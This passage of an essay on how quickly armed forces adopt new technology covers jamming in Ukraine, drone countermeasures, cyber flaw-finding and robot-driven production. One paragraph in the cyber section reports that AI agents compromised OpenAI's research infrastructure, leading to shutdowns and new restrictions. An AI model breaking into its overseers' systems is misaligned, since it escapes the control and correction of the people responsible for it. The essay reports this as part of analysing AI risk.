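To use a new device, armed forces have to fit it to aircraft and ships, train people and change their tactics. The history of electricity suggests how long this can take. Ding and Dafoe note that factories saved little energy when they swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Weak industry can also limit the benefit of being first. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry could not make full use of the technology. Its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

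The war in Ukraine provides recent cases with known dates, though most involve ordinary electronics rather than AI. Daniel Patt, who co-wrote the Hudson Institute report on Ukraine's sea drones, told a House subcommittee in 2024 about the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals. He said the share of these shells hitting their targets fell from about 70 per cent to about 6 per cent after six weeks of Russian jamming. Six weeks is well under the Second World War median of about four months. Russia already had the equipment it needed, as Germany did when it faced the Leigh Light.

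Countermeasures that needed new weapons took longer. Ukraine's sea drones made their first large attack on the harbour at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022, and Russia began hunting them with helicopters. On 31 December 2024, 26 months after the raid, Ukraine's military intelligence announced that a sea drone had shot down a helicopter with a missile. Both governments publicize successes more readily than failures, so these dates are a weaker record than the one McCue had for the Bay of Biscay.

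AI has its most direct use in the small attack drones that Russia and Ukraine fly by the thousand. Jammers cut the radio link between drone and pilot, often in the last few hundred metres. Software can then recognize the target and steer the drone the rest of the way. Another solution is a thin optical cable that unreels behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands. Russian forces began using cable-guided drones in 2024, and Ukrainian units had many of their own by the following year. The cable limits the drone's range, but it can't be jammed and needs no AI. A side without AI may therefore find a crude answer, comparable to Dönitz's order to stay submerged, to a problem that its enemy solved with software.

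Preparing an operation can take longer than all the technical work. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones launched from lorries deep inside Russia. According to the Ukrainian security service, software could take over if a drone lost its link. President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months to prepare. Much of that time was spent getting lorries and drones into place undetected, and better software would have done little to shorten that work.

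AI has a better chance of shortening the feedback stage, provided that the data exist. If a shell normally hits 70 per cent of the time, the chance of two or fewer hits in ten shots is about one in 600. A result that low is enough to show that something has changed, and a program that read every gun's reports could flag the problem within a day. In the Bay of Biscay, by contrast, aircraft made only 18 sightings in all of October 1942, so no analyst, human or AI, could have got a reliable answer from the first week of that month.

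Quick analysis also depends on organizations sharing information. An AI system might have connected the captured Rotterdam radar with the U-boat losses in an afternoon instead of six months, but only if someone had given it access to both the Luftwaffe's files and the German navy's. Faster analysis could not have hastened the navigator's error that gave the Allies an SN-2 radar, though better interception of the radar's signals might have made the captured set unnecessary.

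### Cyber operations

Cyber operations have the shortest path from discovery to use, because a flaw in a widely used program is itself an opening for attack. The attacker has nothing to manufacture, can often rehearse on a copy of the same program, and sees at once whether the method worked. In the formula, nearly all the attacker's time is research, so faster research shortens almost the whole cycle.

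Defenders have more stages to complete than attackers. After finding a flaw, a program's maintainers have to write a correction, test it and get every user to install it. If finding the flaw takes 30 days and correcting it takes another 30, cutting the search to one day reduces the defender's total from 60 days to 31, which is about 1.9 times as fast. An attacker who needs 30 days to find the flaw and two to use it goes from 32 days to three, more than ten times as fast. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software during its first weeks in a programme for defenders, and that the difficulty in cyber defence has moved from finding flaws to correcting them fast enough. The company was describing its own product, but its report is consistent with this calculation.

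Defenders have one advantage, because they can search their own programs for flaws before anyone else sees the code. An attack also reveals the flaw it uses. Once a victim recognizes the flaw, other users can install a fix, so the attacker's gain may last only days. A state that wanted a lasting effect would need a supply of flaws and a way to choose when to use each one, much as Britain had to choose when to use Window.

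The owner of such systems also has to keep them under control, which adds a stage that can slow the research. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which it trained its models, restored it with new restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power given to experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Increased use by other, less capable models offset about 85 per cent of the fall, according to OpenAI. A government in a war might accept more risk than OpenAI did, but it would then depend on tools that it trusted less.

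### Speeding up production

Production and delivery took more than half of the time needed to field the SCR-584, and AI might shorten them too. Forethought expects an "industrial explosion" to follow the explosion in research. If AI and skilful robots could do almost all skilled manual work, factories could make the parts for more robots, power plants and factories, and output would no longer depend on the number of workers.

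This assumes a kind of robot that does not exist yet. In 2025 Forethought itself compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". It sees two barriers, control and cost. Better AI would help directly with control. For cost, Forethought points to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, ten doublings would cut their price by a factor of about 24.

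The solar doublings took about three years each on average, so robots would need to double much faster to matter in a war. Wartime penicillin shows that faster doubling is possible, since monthly output doubled about fourteen times in three years. Penicillin firms had an existing product, government help with scarce equipment, a customer who would take all they made, and brewers, mould experts and chemical engineers from related industries. The first skilful robots would have fewer such advantages. Forethought concedes that people would have to build them and that the start would be fairly gradual, although AI could design the robots and direct the human workers in the meantime.

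Anthropic is more cautious about the link between the two explosions. It expects robotics to follow soon after AI systems that can improve themselves, but writes that such systems alone would not immediately change industrial production. A country that wanted fast factories in a war would need to have built most of the robots and secured their power and materials before the fighting began, much as the United States already had its radio industry in 1940.

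Even with fast factories, a third kind of delay would remain, between production and first use in battle. If AI had done all the work on the SCR-584 radar up to the Army's order ten times faster, and robots had done the redesign and tooling ten times faster, the radar would have reached its first battle in 12 months instead of 39. Nine of those 12 months would have been the time between the first factory set and Anzio, which surviving accounts attribute to bureaucracy.
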